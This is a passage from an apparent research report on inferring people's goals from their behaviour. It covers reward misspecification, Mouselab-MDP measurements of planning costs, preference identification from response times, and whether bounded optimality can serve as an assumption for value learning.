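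A slightly wrong discount can be more damaging. Suppose a person discounts the future at 0.90 per step, but the observer assumes 0.91. A reward of 910 for arriving at a place, followed by a penalty of 1,000 one step later, looks neutral to the observer, because 0.91 × 1,000 = 910. The observer can therefore include both in the inferred reward without changing any predicted choice. But at the person's actual discount, the penalty is worth only 900 on arrival, so the inferred reward makes each visit worth an extra 10. If everything the person really cares about is worth at most 1, this extra 10 outweighs all of it. The same problem arises if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions change the state.

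Few observers would choose a reward function that includes an advance of 910, and a preference for simple goals would usually exclude it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of these results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

Hong and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about wrong discounts because they assume that only one reward function fits. Skalse and Abate object that this is seldom true. They also object to measuring error by the ordinary distance between rewards, because a very small reward function and its negative are close but rank policies in opposite orders. Both objections seem right, but Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that the worst cases are uncommon when the observer already knows the general form of the goal.

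Errors about which options a person could choose from can matter as much as errors about noise or discounting. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan in which such errors sometimes had catastrophic results. An observer who includes in M a program the person can't run makes this kind of error, because the person then appears to have rejected an option they never had.

### Acting when several goals fit

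An observer who can't narrow the possibilities down to one reward function may still be able to help. Most methods pick one of the reward functions that fit and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose considering all of them and choosing the action x with the smallest possible loss in the worst case:

choose x to minimise the largest loss(R, x) over all reward functions R that fit.

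Suppose the data available to a shopping app leave two possibilities: the shopper values getting the better-value pack at 15 pence, or values getting the lower price tag at 15 pence. On four trips in five, the same pack has both advantages, so the app can recommend it without risk. On the other trips, either recommendation could lose the shopper 15 pence, but choosing by coin toss limits the expected loss to 7.5 pence. Averaged over all trips, the smallest worst-case loss is therefore 1.5 pence, which Lazzati and Metelli call the uninformativeness of the data for the task. It would be zero if the only uncertainty were whether the better pack was worth 10 or 20 pence more, because the app would recommend that pack either way.

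If the app had to report a reward function instead of recommending a pack, the safest choice would be 7.5 pence for each advantage, which is halfway between the two candidates and matches neither. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the most robust reward function may be one that the data have ruled out.

Their guarantee depends on the true reward function being among those that fit the behaviour, and a wrong planner model can exclude it. For example, an app that assumes the shopper can divide without effort rules out the possibility that the shopper wants only good value. It then recommends the smaller pack whenever that pack has the lower price tag, and calculates that the worst possible loss is zero, although a shopper who does want only good value loses 15 pence each time.

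One possible safeguard is for the app to assume only a limit on the shopper's loss, as Kim and colleagues do and as Lazzati and Metelli's framework allows. Always choosing the lower price tag costs a shopper who wants only good value 15 pence on one trip in five, or 3 pence per trip on average. If the app allows for a loss of 3 pence, it can't rule out this shopper, so it can no longer guarantee that its advice is risk-free. If it allows for only 1 penny, it rules this shopper out again.

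## What observing deliberation adds

The app that assumed division takes no effort might have avoided its mistake if it had tracked how the shopper chose. If the shopper glances at the two price tags, never turns a pack over to find its weight, and decides within three seconds, they almost certainly haven't worked out the price per kilo.

Bounded optimality is a claim about which program a person runs, so evidence about the program can test it where choices can't. Suppose another shopper reads both weights and does the division, but still takes the pack with the lower price tag on every trip. They make the same choices as the first shopper, but could have made them with less effort by comparing only the tags. So whatever they want from a pack of rice, they aren't bounded-optimal unless they enjoy the arithmetic itself.

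Watching someone deliberate won't always reveal what they want, though. The shopper who wants good value and the one who wants only the lower tag both compare tags, so complete records of their comparisons would be identical. We mainly learn about the feasible set M and the computation cost c from observing deliberation, and we still have to infer the reward.

### Clicking to reveal a plan

Psychologists can't see what people consider while they plan, but they can make people ask for information. In Mouselab-MDP, a computer task that Callaway and colleagues introduced in 2017, participants lead a spider from the centre of a web to its edge. Each location adds or subtracts game money, but the amount stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, which costs $1. Participants can't click once the spider moves, so their clicks give a rough record of their planning.

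In the standard version, the largest gains and losses are at the edge. The table shows what one click is worth in a simplified web with two routes. The participant takes the inspected route if the click reveals a gain, and otherwise takes the other route, which is worth 0 on average.

| Location | Possible amounts | Average gain from one click | After the $1 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | −4, −2, 2, 4 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
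| Second step | −8, −4, 4, 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Third step | −48, −24, 24, 48 | 18 | 17 |

A good planner inspects the edge first. Many people start near the centre instead, or move without clicking. If someone who never clicks is bounded-optimal and cares about game money, inspecting the edge must feel at least as bad to them as losing $17 on top of the fee.

Felso, Jain and Lieder (2020), in *Measuring the costs of planning*, proposed working backwards from clicks to such costs. They reported that a high cost of considering future outcomes may go with both neglecting the long term and acting without a plan. Felso (2024), in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs*, developed the method further, with five costs:

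- a cost for each step into the future that a location lies;
- a fixed cost for any click;
- a cost for moving the mouse across the screen;
- a cost for inspecting a location before the ones that lead to it;
- a cost for inspecting a location before the ones that follow it.

No single cost explains every pattern, so several are needed. In the simplified web, for example, starting near the centre is never best if the only cost is w per step. A click on the first step is worth making only if w is at most 0.50, and even at 0.50 a click on the third step gains 17 − 1.50 = 15.50. Someone who starts near the centre must be choosing partly at random or have some other cost, such as a reluctance to skip ahead.

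Each click's score is the expected improvement in the final route minus the costs. To keep the calculation manageable, Felso scores every click as if it were the last. The probability of a click rises exponentially with its score, as in Boltzmann rationality. Multiplying the probabilities of all a person's clicks gives the likelihood of a set of costs. Felso tries six sizes for each of the five costs and four levels of noise, which makes 31,104 combinations, and picks the one with the highest likelihood.

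### How well the method recovers costs

Felso fitted the model to 122 people, then simulated 122 participants with the inferred costs. The rank correlation between the simulated participants' true and recovered costs ranged from 0.54 for the fixed cost to 0.88 for mouse movement, and was 0.77 for looking ahead. Recovery was fairly good, but the simulated participants followed the model exactly.

A second experiment, with 335 people, was a harder test because Felso imposed known costs on real planners. After each click, participants had to wait for

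a × (steps into the future) + b

seconds, where a was 0, 2, 5 or 10 and b was 2, 5 or 10. Someone with a = 5 and b = 2 waited 7 seconds after inspecting the first step and 17 after inspecting the third. Everyone also played some rounds without delays, so that Felso could allow for the costs they already had.

Using the inferred costs, Felso could classify a person's a as high or low with 70 per cent accuracy and b with 51 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The poor result for b may not reflect a flaw in the method, since people clicked much less when there were delays (1.7 times per round instead of 3.6) but not detectably less when b was larger. Even for a, the inferred costs explained only 13 per cent of the variation in what Felso had imposed. Felso summarises the results as reliably recovering the cost of looking ahead for around 70 per cent of people, which is generous for a two-way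 classification. The experimenter also adds the cost of waiting from outside, so the experiment doesn't directly show that the method can measure mental effort.

The clicks also did not show clearly which costs people have. The model with all five costs fitted the 122 people best as a group, even after a penalty for its complexity, but it was the best model for almost no individual. A model with only the mouse cost was best for 19 per cent of people, and one with only the fixed cost was best for 16 per cent. Felso also simulated data from the three models that did best for the group. Simulated data that seemed to come from the five-cost model were almost equally likely to have come from either of the other two.

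### Why the experimenter has to know the reward

All of this depends on the experimenter setting the rewards. Felso knows what each location pays and assumes that participants want the money, so any failure to look must come from cost or noise. Without that assumption, the clicks would be ambiguous in the same way as choices, because we could always suppose that a participant simply wanted to click where they did. Clicks are part of a person's policy, so Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem applies to clicks and moves together.

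Less absurd alternatives arise even in the laboratory. Participants earned 1 cent for every $5 of game money, so in the simplified web they gave up the equivalent of about 3.4 cents by not inspecting the edge. They may have found planning hard, or they may not have cared about 3.4 cents. Felso also tested a larger model, which let people discount later gains and value extra money less and less, and it fitted the clicks better than the model with only five costs. Felso kept the simpler model because simulations of the larger one poorly reproduced how often each person inspected the edge (a correlation of 0.23, against 0.59 for the simpler model). That is a reasonable basis for preferring the simpler model, but it doesn't show that participants valued the money as the experimenter assumed.

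Misunderstanding the rules can also make people appear to find planning more effortful. In a later study with 710 people, looking ahead seemed to take older participants more effort. The correlation between age and this effort was no longer significant after Felso removed 41 people who always clicked from the centre outwards, some of whom may have thought the rules required it.

### What response times reveal

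An observer can often time decisions, even though most leave no record of clicks. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) prove in *Time Will Tell* that response times can reveal a preference when choices are noisy and the distribution of the noise is unknown.

Suppose the office worker's tastes vary from day to day. On 80 days out of 100 the lift is better by 1, and on the other 20 the stairs are better by 9. The worker takes the lift on 80 per cent of days, but on average the stairs are better by 1. An observer who sees only the choices can't rule out that the stairs are better on average without assuming something about the noise, for instance that it is symmetric.

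Timing helps because people decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Psychologists have found this many times, with tasks as simple as saying which of two numbers is larger. According to the story just told, the worker would choose the stairs very quickly and the lift slowly, so the story is wrong if their stairs choices aren't especially quick.

Let p be the share of days on which the worker takes the lift, and let F(t) be the share of choices of a given kind that they make within t seconds. The theorem states that the lift is at least as good as the stairs, on average, if

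F_stairs(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F_lift(t) for every t.

This means that, for every time limit, the worker chose the lift within that limit on at least as many days as the stairs. If they chose the lift within one second on 40 days and the stairs within one second on 8, the condition holds at one second. If they chose the stairs that quickly on 20 days and the lift on none, the condition fails and the theorem is inconclusive.

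The idea of the proof is that a choice made within t seconds means the options differed in value by at least some amount d that day. The condition implies that, for every d, days when the lift was better by at least d are at least as common as days when the stairs were better by at least d. The lift is therefore at least as good as the stairs on average.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can even reveal preferences between options that the observer never saw together. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee on three days in four, and tea over juice equally often. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the times to compare are those at the percentile (1 − p)/p, where p is how often tea is chosen. Here that is the 33rd percentile. If the quickest third of the tea-over-coffee choices take up to 1.2 seconds and the quickest third of the tea-over-juice choices take up to 2 seconds, then tea's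 average lead over juice is smaller than its average lead over coffee, so the person prefers juice to coffee. The time at this percentile corresponds to twice tea's average lead, because with symmetric noise tea is ahead by more than that exactly as often as it is behind.

The theorem assumes that response times fall in the same way for both options as the difference grows, though the observer doesn't need to know how fast they fall. A habit violates this assumption. If the worker prefers the stairs but heads for the lift whenever they aren't thinking, their lift choices will be quick and their stairs choices slow. The condition will hold, and the observer will wrongly conclude that they prefer the lift. The theorem also treats mistakes as noise that averages out, so a consistent mistake, such as judging value by the price tag, can mislead the observer too.

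The result is more useful for people who gather evidence as they decide. Psychologists often describe such decisions with drift-diffusion models, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. Economists have derived models of this kind by assuming that people make optimal use of evidence that takes time or effort to gather. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that their condition recovers every preference correctly from data that these models generate, so an observer could apply it without knowing how the person weighs time spent thinking against making a better choice.

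A slow decision can also mean that the choice matters to the person. In the theorem, a slow choice means that the options are close, but the shopper who spent effort comparing tags showed that they had something to gain from it. People take longer over houses than over tea because a mistake about a house could matter more, but among decisions about tea, the slow ones are probably the close ones. An observer who compares times across decisions with different stakes could easily mistake strong wants for weak ones.

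In the published version, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) also apply their tools to data and report "remarkable prediction accuracy". This is encouraging, although a model that infers the wrong preferences can still predict well.

Later work mostly applies the idea to surveys, where people's answers are hard to compare. Liu and Netzer (2023) confirmed in an online survey that response times behave as the theory requires, and found that the usual statistical assumptions about survey answers held for some common questions but not others. *Who Likes It More?* (2025) uses response times to elicit the preferences of groups from noisy and biased answers. *Time is Knowledge* (2024, revised 2026) characterises more generally what response times can detect, including whether one group's average is higher than another's. Response times can also help when social norms make the answers uninformative.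 These results still rely on a link between hidden attitudes and response speed that the observer has to assume or test separately.

### Two reasons to call at poker

Even if we could read a person's program directly, we would still have to interpret it. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. She has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat it only if he holds a pair of tens. That is one of the 990 hands he could hold, but he has been betting very confidently.

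Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out that she will almost certainly win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

Armstrong and Mindermann write out a short program for each motive.

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
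| How she estimates her chance of winning | From her cards and the board | From Bob's behaviour |
| When she calls | If the estimate is above 0.5 | If the estimate is below 0.5 |

Reading Alice's program would show what she wants only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Suppose that in the second program it represents Bob's chance of winning, and that Alice thinks his confidence is a bluff. She then calls because she thinks Bob will lose, as someone who wants money would. The code is the same, and only the meaning of one variable name has changed. This is the negated decomposition again, now inside the program, with a reversed belief instead of a reversed planner.

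Watching more hands would show which program Alice runs, since only the second responds to Bob's behaviour, but not necessarily why she runs it. If she calls whenever Bob looks confident, she may want him to win, or she may think confident players are bluffing. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice we could watch her when she knows Bob's cards, but that interpreting people this way already involves many normative assumptions.

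We could try to find out what the variable represents by changing the situation and seeing how the variable responds. If it rises when Alice sees that Bob's cards are weak and falls when she sees that they are strong, it probably represents her chance of winning. This is a good test, but it assumes Alice knows the rules of poker. If she wrongly believed that low hands win, the variable would move the other way but still represent her chance of winning as she saw it. So to find out what a variable represents, we have to assume that the person is reasonably competent at something, which is again an assumption about the planner. It seems a much safer assumption than a guess about whether Alice wants money or Bob. For a human Alice, though, we would first have to find the variable in her brain, where nothing is labelled.

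Mouselab-MDP largely avoids this difficulty because the experimenter designs the symbols. Clicking a location reveals the amount there, and the experimenter explains this to participants in the instructions.

### Carrying a cost out of the laboratory

To learn what people value, an observer could measure how burdensome they find deliberation in experiments, where the experimenter sets the reward, and then assume they find it equally burdensome in daily life, where the reward is unknown. That assumption is another exclusion restriction.

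The evidence that planning costs stay the same is thin. Felso compared the 122 participants with 116 others who had played in webs where the large amounts were near the centre or spread evenly. The costs of looking ahead and of clicking didn't differ significantly between the groups. But the average cost of inspecting a location before the ones that follow it was 4.3 in the original web, 1.2 when the large amounts were near the centre and 2.1 when they were spread evenly. Working backwards from the edge is a good strategy in the original web, so this "cost" may partly reflect that strategy. The cost of moving the mouse also differed, perhaps because some participants didn't have to start each round by clicking at the centre. Each web had different participants, and Felso didn't retest anyone to see whether their costs were stable.

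The study of 710 people also tested whether the inferred costs were related to life outside the task, using questionnaires about planning, regrets, life satisfaction and psychiatric symptoms. After allowing for demographic differences and IQ, the costs didn't help to predict any of these. Felso suggests that the costs may change from day to day or that the questionnaires may be inaccurate. For now, a person's costs in the spider's web task are not a sound basis for interpreting their decisions elsewhere, such as how they save for a pension.

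Part of the trouble is knowing which dislike to carry over from the web to other decisions. Locations further into the future were also further away on the screen, so someone who avoided them may have disliked thinking ahead or disliked moving the mouse. Both dislikes predict similar clicks in the web, but only a dislike of thinking ahead would explain why somebody hasn't looked into a pension. Felso proposes arranging the locations so that those further into the future aren't always further away on the screen, or letting people ask for amounts aloud.

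The units don't automatically carry over to other decisions either. In the first experiment, looking one step further ahead cost people an average of $1.16 in game money, or about a quarter of a cent in real money. The opportunity cost of an hour spent on pensions also depends on what else the person wants, which is what the observer was trying to find out.

An observer also can't check whether the measured costs carry over to tasks where the reward is unknown, because if a person's behaviour there doesn't match those costs, a different reward function can usually explain the mismatch. Researchers can only test whether costs carry over between tasks where they know the reward, and hope that the pattern continues. A cost that stayed the same across a dozen such tasks, including some that resemble shopping or saving, would deserve much more trust than one measured in a single game.

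Rough estimates of planning costs may be enough for some purposes. If the rice shopper cares only about value, knowing that comparing tags takes some effort is enough to rule out a wish for poor value. How much they want good value is harder to determine, because the upper limit rises in proportion to the extra cost of dividing. If laboratory tests can't establish whether that cost is 4 pence or 8, the limit could be 20 pence or 40. To recommend a pack, a shopping app needs to know only whether the shopper wants good or poor value. To decide whether a better pack is worth a longer walk, it would need to know how much they want good value, and no current method measures a person's planning costs precisely enough for that.

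## Whether people are optimal, and for whose goals

Exact measurements of planning costs would help an observer only if people used their limited computation well and in pursuit of their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt the second condition. They accept that resource rationality could in theory supply priors on human planners, but object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

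### Evolution's goals and a person's own

Suppose that evolution has given someone the best feasible program for leaving descendants. An observer who assumes bounded optimality looks for reward functions under which this program is the best feasible one. These will always include leaving descendants, but may not include what the person wants.

For example, suppose someone finishes any sweet food in sight. When food was scarce, this habit helped people survive and have children. This person has plenty of food, wants no children and would like to lose weight. An observer who knows some history can account for the change in environment by judging the habit in the conditions that produced it. But the habit helped people have children in those conditions, so the observer may still get the person's goals wrong and conclude that they want children.

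Icard lists several things that "utility" can mean in this kind of analysis: a score set by an experimenter, evolutionary fitness, pleasure, the preferences that choices reveal, and what is objectively good. Only some of these are the person's own goals, and a program that is best for one may be poor for another.

The objection is weaker for abilities that serve almost any goal. Judging distances and recognising faces help both someone who wants ten children and someone who wants to paint. If evolution made people good at these things, an observer can use that to work out what people can do without assuming they share evolution's goals. Appetites, fears and habits that served one narrow purpose are more of a problem, and they are often what the observer is trying to interpret.

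### Optimising by learning or by deliberation

People can have goals other than reproductive fitness even if evolution worked perfectly. *Cognitively bounded rational analyses and the crucial role of theories of subjective utility* (Lewis and Howes, 2020) cites research on which internal rewards would give a limited learner the greatest fitness. An animal that can't work out which foods lead to more descendants may do better if it likes sweetness. It will then learn to find sweet things, and an observer who assumes that it learned well will correctly infer that it likes sweetness.

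The evolution objection is therefore strongest if evolution shaped people's programs directly. If evolution shaped what people find rewarding, and people then learned how to get it, an observer could recover people's own goals. But what reinforces a habit isn't always what the person wants on reflection. Someone may have learned to check their phone every few minutes because a pleasant message occasionally arrives, and wish they had never started.

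Lieder and Griffiths say that learning also requires enough relevant experience, and that their method is hard to apply while people are adapting to a new environment or when a situation is rare and has no serious consequences. An observer should therefore trust the assumption more for someone's weekly shopping than for a pension they choose only once.

Lieder and Griffiths add that if many mechanisms perform almost equally well, adaptation need not find the best one. If the better-value pack were worth 25 pence more to the rice shopper than the other, dividing would score 18 and comparing price tags 17. A shopper who compared tags would lose only a penny per trip and might never notice. An observer who allows for a loss of 1 penny must therefore raise the upper limit on that extra value from 20 pence to 25, and each further penny of allowed loss raises it by another 5.

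The direction of the preference is more certain, because a shopper who even slightly preferred poor value would lose more than 3 pence per trip by comparing tags.

When people deliberately work out how to make a decision, the goals they use are most clearly their own. But this is also when we have least reason to expect them to find the best program, because finding it is usually harder than making the decision. Lieder and Griffiths instead leave the optimising to evolution and learning, which makes it less certain whose goals the resulting program serves.

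### Anderson's argument in reverse

Psychologists originally assumed optimality to solve an identification problem of their own. In 1978 John Anderson argued that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, so experiments alone can't show which one people use. In 1990 he proposed rational analysis, in which the researcher specifies the goal, describes the environment, assumes as little as possible about people's limits, and works out the best behaviour. If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

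Psychologists can't observe mental states directly, their data are often sparse and noisy, and they have endless models to consider, as Davis explains in *Rational representations of uncertainty*. Assuming that the mind solves a particular problem well helps by narrowing the search. Icard adds that harder problems tend to have fewer good solutions. Many programs can tell day from night, for instance, but far fewer can read handwriting, so a program that reads well is more likely to resemble what people do.

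In the notation p(R) = π, Anderson fixes the reward function R and looks for the planner p, whereas someone inferring values from behaviour fixes p and looks for R. For the student with two states and two actions, fixing R still left 64 of the 256 planners possible, which is why Anderson also needed to assume optimality.

This makes it easy to argue in a circle. In the anchoring example, making two adjustments was best when each one cost between 3.75 and 7.5 times as much as a percentage point of error. Suppose a psychologist assumes that people value a point of accuracy at 1, sees them make two adjustments, and estimates that each adjustment costs 5. If an observer then uses that estimate to infer values from the same behaviour, they will conclude that a point of accuracy is worth between 0.67 and 1.33 to these people. That range contains 1 because the cost estimate assumed 1, so it is not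 evidence for the assumption. To learn anything about how much people value accuracy, the observer needs a cost estimate from a different task, where the goal was known independently.

### How close people come to the optimum

The reading experiment by Lewis and colleagues provides some of the best evidence that people use computation well. As Icard reports, the researchers rewarded speed and accuracy in three proportions. For each, they calculated the best reading strategy from the payoffs and the known delays in the eye and brain, instead of fitting it to the readers' behaviour. People came close to the optimum in all three conditions and adjusted how long they looked at each string when the payoffs changed. Models without the delays matched people less well.

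Few models with adjustable costs have passed a test like this. But reading is one of the most practised things people do, and the experimenters set the goal, so the result supports the assumption much more for skilled eye movements than for decisions about careers or savings.

In another common experiment, people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as they can. Lieder and Griffiths report that people wait longer before answering than the best stopping rule prescribes. This is suboptimal only if points are all they want. Suppose someone can answer in 2 seconds with 80 per cent accuracy or in 2.5 seconds with 90 per cent accuracy. The faster option earns 0.40 points per second and the slower one 0.36. But if each error feels as bad as losing a point, the slower option is better, worth 0.32 points per second against 0.30. So even in the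 laboratory, a small error in the assumed goal can make good planning look suboptimal.

Limited capacity can also look like a bad strategy. In *Optimal, resource-rational or sub-optimal?*, Bejjanki and Aslin (2020) discuss studies in which children younger than 8 to 12 were much worse than adults at combining several sources of information. They and their colleagues found that 6- and 7-year-olds combined sources as well as adults when the task was simpler. The younger children apparently had the right method but couldn't carry it out in a complicated task.

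Other apparent successes are less convincing because the researchers considered too few programs. Suppose that on each turn exactly one of two buttons pays, the left one 70 per cent of the time. People often press the left button on about 70 per cent of turns, which pays off 58 per cent of the time, although always pressing left would pay off 70 per cent of the time. One explanation is that people imagine a single outcome and act on it, because imagining more takes time. Imagining three outcomes and going with the majority would raise their success rate only to about 61 per cent. Stopping at one may well be best among programs that work by imagining outcomes, but a program that always presses left does better without imagining any.

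Davis makes a similar criticism of the field. Researchers often start with the ideal solution for a mind without limits and then ask how a limited mind should approximate it, but simple rules sometimes do better with the same resources. Showing that people approximate the ideal efficiently therefore doesn't show that they are bounded-optimal.

Rahnev (2020) says in *Resource-rational analysis versus resource-rational humans* that people usually fall short of the optimum even in very simple laboratory tasks. He compares thinking to running. Almost everyone sprints 60 metres and jogs 1,000, so people clearly adapt to their limits, but few jog at the best pace. This seems a fair summary of the evidence, and it justifies giving more weight to planners near the optimum, but not ruling out the others.

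Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus (2020) are more critical in *Computational limits don't fully explain human cognitive limitations*. They point to people who drive drunk, die taking selfies, or forget to pull the ripcord when parachuting. They also argue that ordinary memory can't be at the limit of what neurons allow, because people can improve it greatly with tricks such as imagining items along a familiar route.

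Lieder and Griffiths reply that isolated lapses prove little, because a good mechanism only has to work well on average. They also suggest that memory may be better suited to problems that mattered during evolution, such as finding one's way and dealing with other people, than to remembering ten-digit numbers. Both replies are reasonable as psychology, but the appeal to evolution creates a problem for anyone inferring values, because it defends the claim that people are optimal by changing what they are optimal for. The more an observer relies on this appeal, the more serious Armstrong and Mindermann's objection becomes.

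### Revising the limits until the model fits

Critics also complain that resource-rational analysis could explain anything. When a model's predictions fail, Lieder and Griffiths tell researchers to revise either the assumed limits or the assumed problem. Rahnev objects that for most experiments it isn't hard to find assumptions that make people look nearly rational. Ernest Davis and Marcus add that the claim that people are optimal within their limits is empty when taken to the extreme, because a brain's architecture always constrains what it does.

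Rahnev gives the example that people underuse probabilities they are told. Suppose someone pays £2 for a 10 per cent chance of £10. Perhaps they treat 10 per cent as if it were 20 and make the best decision on that basis, or perhaps they understand the odds reasonably well and decide badly. A researcher who can choose how people represent probabilities can always give the first explanation. Rahnev therefore thinks that claims about human rationality require models whose limits researchers have fixed in advance, and notes that very few papers test such models.

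Lieder and Griffiths had already called the freedom to revise limits a "double-edged sword", because careless researchers could use it to explain away genuinely irrational behaviour. They recommend measuring the limits independently where possible. Otherwise, they recommend judging a model by how well it predicts things it wasn't designed to explain, and then testing the assumed limits in later studies. Their method also lets researchers stop after a reasonable attempt to model the limits and accept that people fall short of the optimum.

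In their reply to the critics, they add that optimality is a tool for finding good hypotheses, not a claim about what people are like. Its success shows that the tool is useful, but not that people are optimal. This is a good answer for psychologists, who can test a hypothesis about memory, for example, in further experiments. It is less helpful to an observer who is trying to infer people's values and uses optimality to decide which reward functions to accept. If the assumption is false, the observer may accept the wrong one, and later behaviour may not reveal the error.

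### A student who keeps putting off work

Present bias is a hard case because it could be a want, a limit or a mistake. Suppose a student plans on Sunday to write on Monday, but rests when Monday comes. Resting is worth 6 at the time, and writing is worth 10 a day later. These choices make sense if the student gives half weight to any benefit that isn't immediate. On Sunday both benefits are in the future, so writing counts for 5 and resting for 3. On Monday writing still counts for 5, but resting now counts for 6.

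There are at least three explanations for the half weight:

| Explanation | Why later benefits get half weight | Value of writing to the student on Monday (resting is worth 6) | Help that would suit the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the present more | They matter half as much to the student | 5 | Let the student rest |
| Finds it costly to look ahead | The student has only a vague impression of them, and sensibly doesn't rely on it | 10 | Work out the consequences and show them |
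| Makes a mistake | The student could picture them easily, but habitually neglects them | 10 | Send reminders or set a firm deadline |

All three predict the same choices on both days. Assuming bounded optimality rules out the mistake but doesn't decide between the other two. Lieder and Griffiths list hyperbolic discounting, which produces similar reversals, among the biases that resource rationality can explain. This shows that the effort of looking ahead could explain this student's choices, but not that it does.

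An assistant could test this by working out the benefits of writing and showing them to the student, so that the student doesn't have to look ahead. If the student was resting because looking ahead was too hard, they should start to write. If they care more about the present, they should go on resting. But a vivid description of Tuesday might also make the student care more about Tuesday, and then the assistant would have changed the preference it was trying to measure. A student who goes on resting may also still be making a mistake.

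If the assistant has to act without a test, it can compare the possible losses. Persuading the student to write loses them 1 if they value the present more, while letting them rest loses them 4 if either of the other explanations is right. As long as resting is worth 6 in every case, the assistant should encourage writing unless it is more than 80 per cent sure that the student values the present more.

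Even then, the assistant would have to decide which day's preference to respect. On Sunday the student would be glad if somebody locked away their games for Monday, but on Monday they would want them back. If the student really values the present more, neither preference is a mistake, and more evidence about how the student plans won't determine which one the assistant should serve.

Ernest Davis and Marcus argue that most people can remember times when impatience caused them large, foreseeable losses. Lieder and Griffiths answer that deciding how long to think also takes thought, so even a resource-rational person will sometimes be too impulsive and sometimes think too much. An observer can therefore check whether someone errs in both directions. A student who starts some papers too late and others too early might be following a good general rule. If they start every paper too late, that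 explanation is less plausible, unless starting too early would have been much worse.

### Whether avoiding effort is something people want

So far, this report has treated the drawbacks of thinking as separate from what a person wants, but people who dislike mental effort presumably want to avoid it. Lewis and Howes suggest that if thinking has some drawback besides the time it takes, such as being unpleasant, utility should depend on the person's internal state as well as on what happens in the world. On this view, avoiding effort is one of the person's goals.

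The same program is best whether effort is counted as part of the reward or subtracted separately, so choices can't show which is right. The distinction does matter for an assistant. Suppose the rice shopper values the better pack at 15 pence more than the other. An app that always gets them the better pack, instead of 80 per cent of the time, gains them 3 pence per trip and saves them the 3 pence of effort that comparing tags takes. If the app first asks questions that take 8 pence of effort to answer, the shopper would be better off without it. An assistant can therefore ignore the effort it saves people when it decides which pack is best, but it has to count the effort it demands from them.

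It also matters why a person avoids effort. If they avoid thinking only because it takes time away from other things, they should be willing to think when they have nothing else to do. Someone who is bored in a waiting room and still turns down an easy puzzle with a small prize probably dislikes the effort itself. Other people enjoy the effort. Someone doing a crossword wants to work out the answers, so an assistant that supplied them would spoil the fun.

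People can also dislike effort and wish that they didn't. The student may find writing unpleasant and still want to become someone who writes every day. If an assistant counts the dislike as something the student wants, it has a reason to help them avoid writing. If it counts the dislike as an obstacle, it has a reason to help them get used to writing. Lewis and Howes call for constrained theories of subjective utility that include mental effort, because otherwise researchers have too much freedom in choosing what lowers utility. Such a theory could predict when the student will avoid writing, but it wouldn't by itself determine whether an assistant should help them avoid it.

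### In what sense the assumption is normative

A defender of bounded optimality could argue that it is an ordinary scientific hypothesis, not a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Researchers can measure the brain's memory and processing speed, although Lieder and Griffiths admit that this is still difficult. They can then give people a known goal and check whether people pursue it as well as those limits allow, as Lewis and colleagues did with reading. If people did so in hundreds of varied tasks, it would be reasonable to expect the same elsewhere.

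Every such test still relies on an assumption about people's goals, such as that they want the money they are paid for correct answers. Behaviour can't establish this, but few people would dispute it. The defender has a good case here, because bounded optimality replaces a large assumption about what people want in life with smaller ones about what they want in experiments, plus the ordinary scientific assumption that they plan in a similar way elsewhere.

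But the assumption also separates what people want from the mistakes they make. Lieder and Griffiths propose that "cognitive bias" should mean a departure from resource rationality rather than from logic or probability theory. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, asks what gives this standard its authority, and how far someone must fall short of it before we call the result an error. Experiments can measure how far people fall short, but they can't determine how large a shortfall counts as an error. In the student's case, where we set that threshold affects whether an assistant sends reminders or leaves the student alone.

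Whether people plan nearly as well as their limits allow is mostly a scientific question. But no experiment could justify the further assumption that an assistant should pursue the goal their planning serves best, which is fully normative. Suppose researchers proved that someone's habits were the best possible use of their brain for leaving descendants. An observer who assumed bounded optimality would have found a goal that fits the person's behaviour perfectly. Yet if the person said they had never wanted children, it would still be wrong for an assistant to help them have some.
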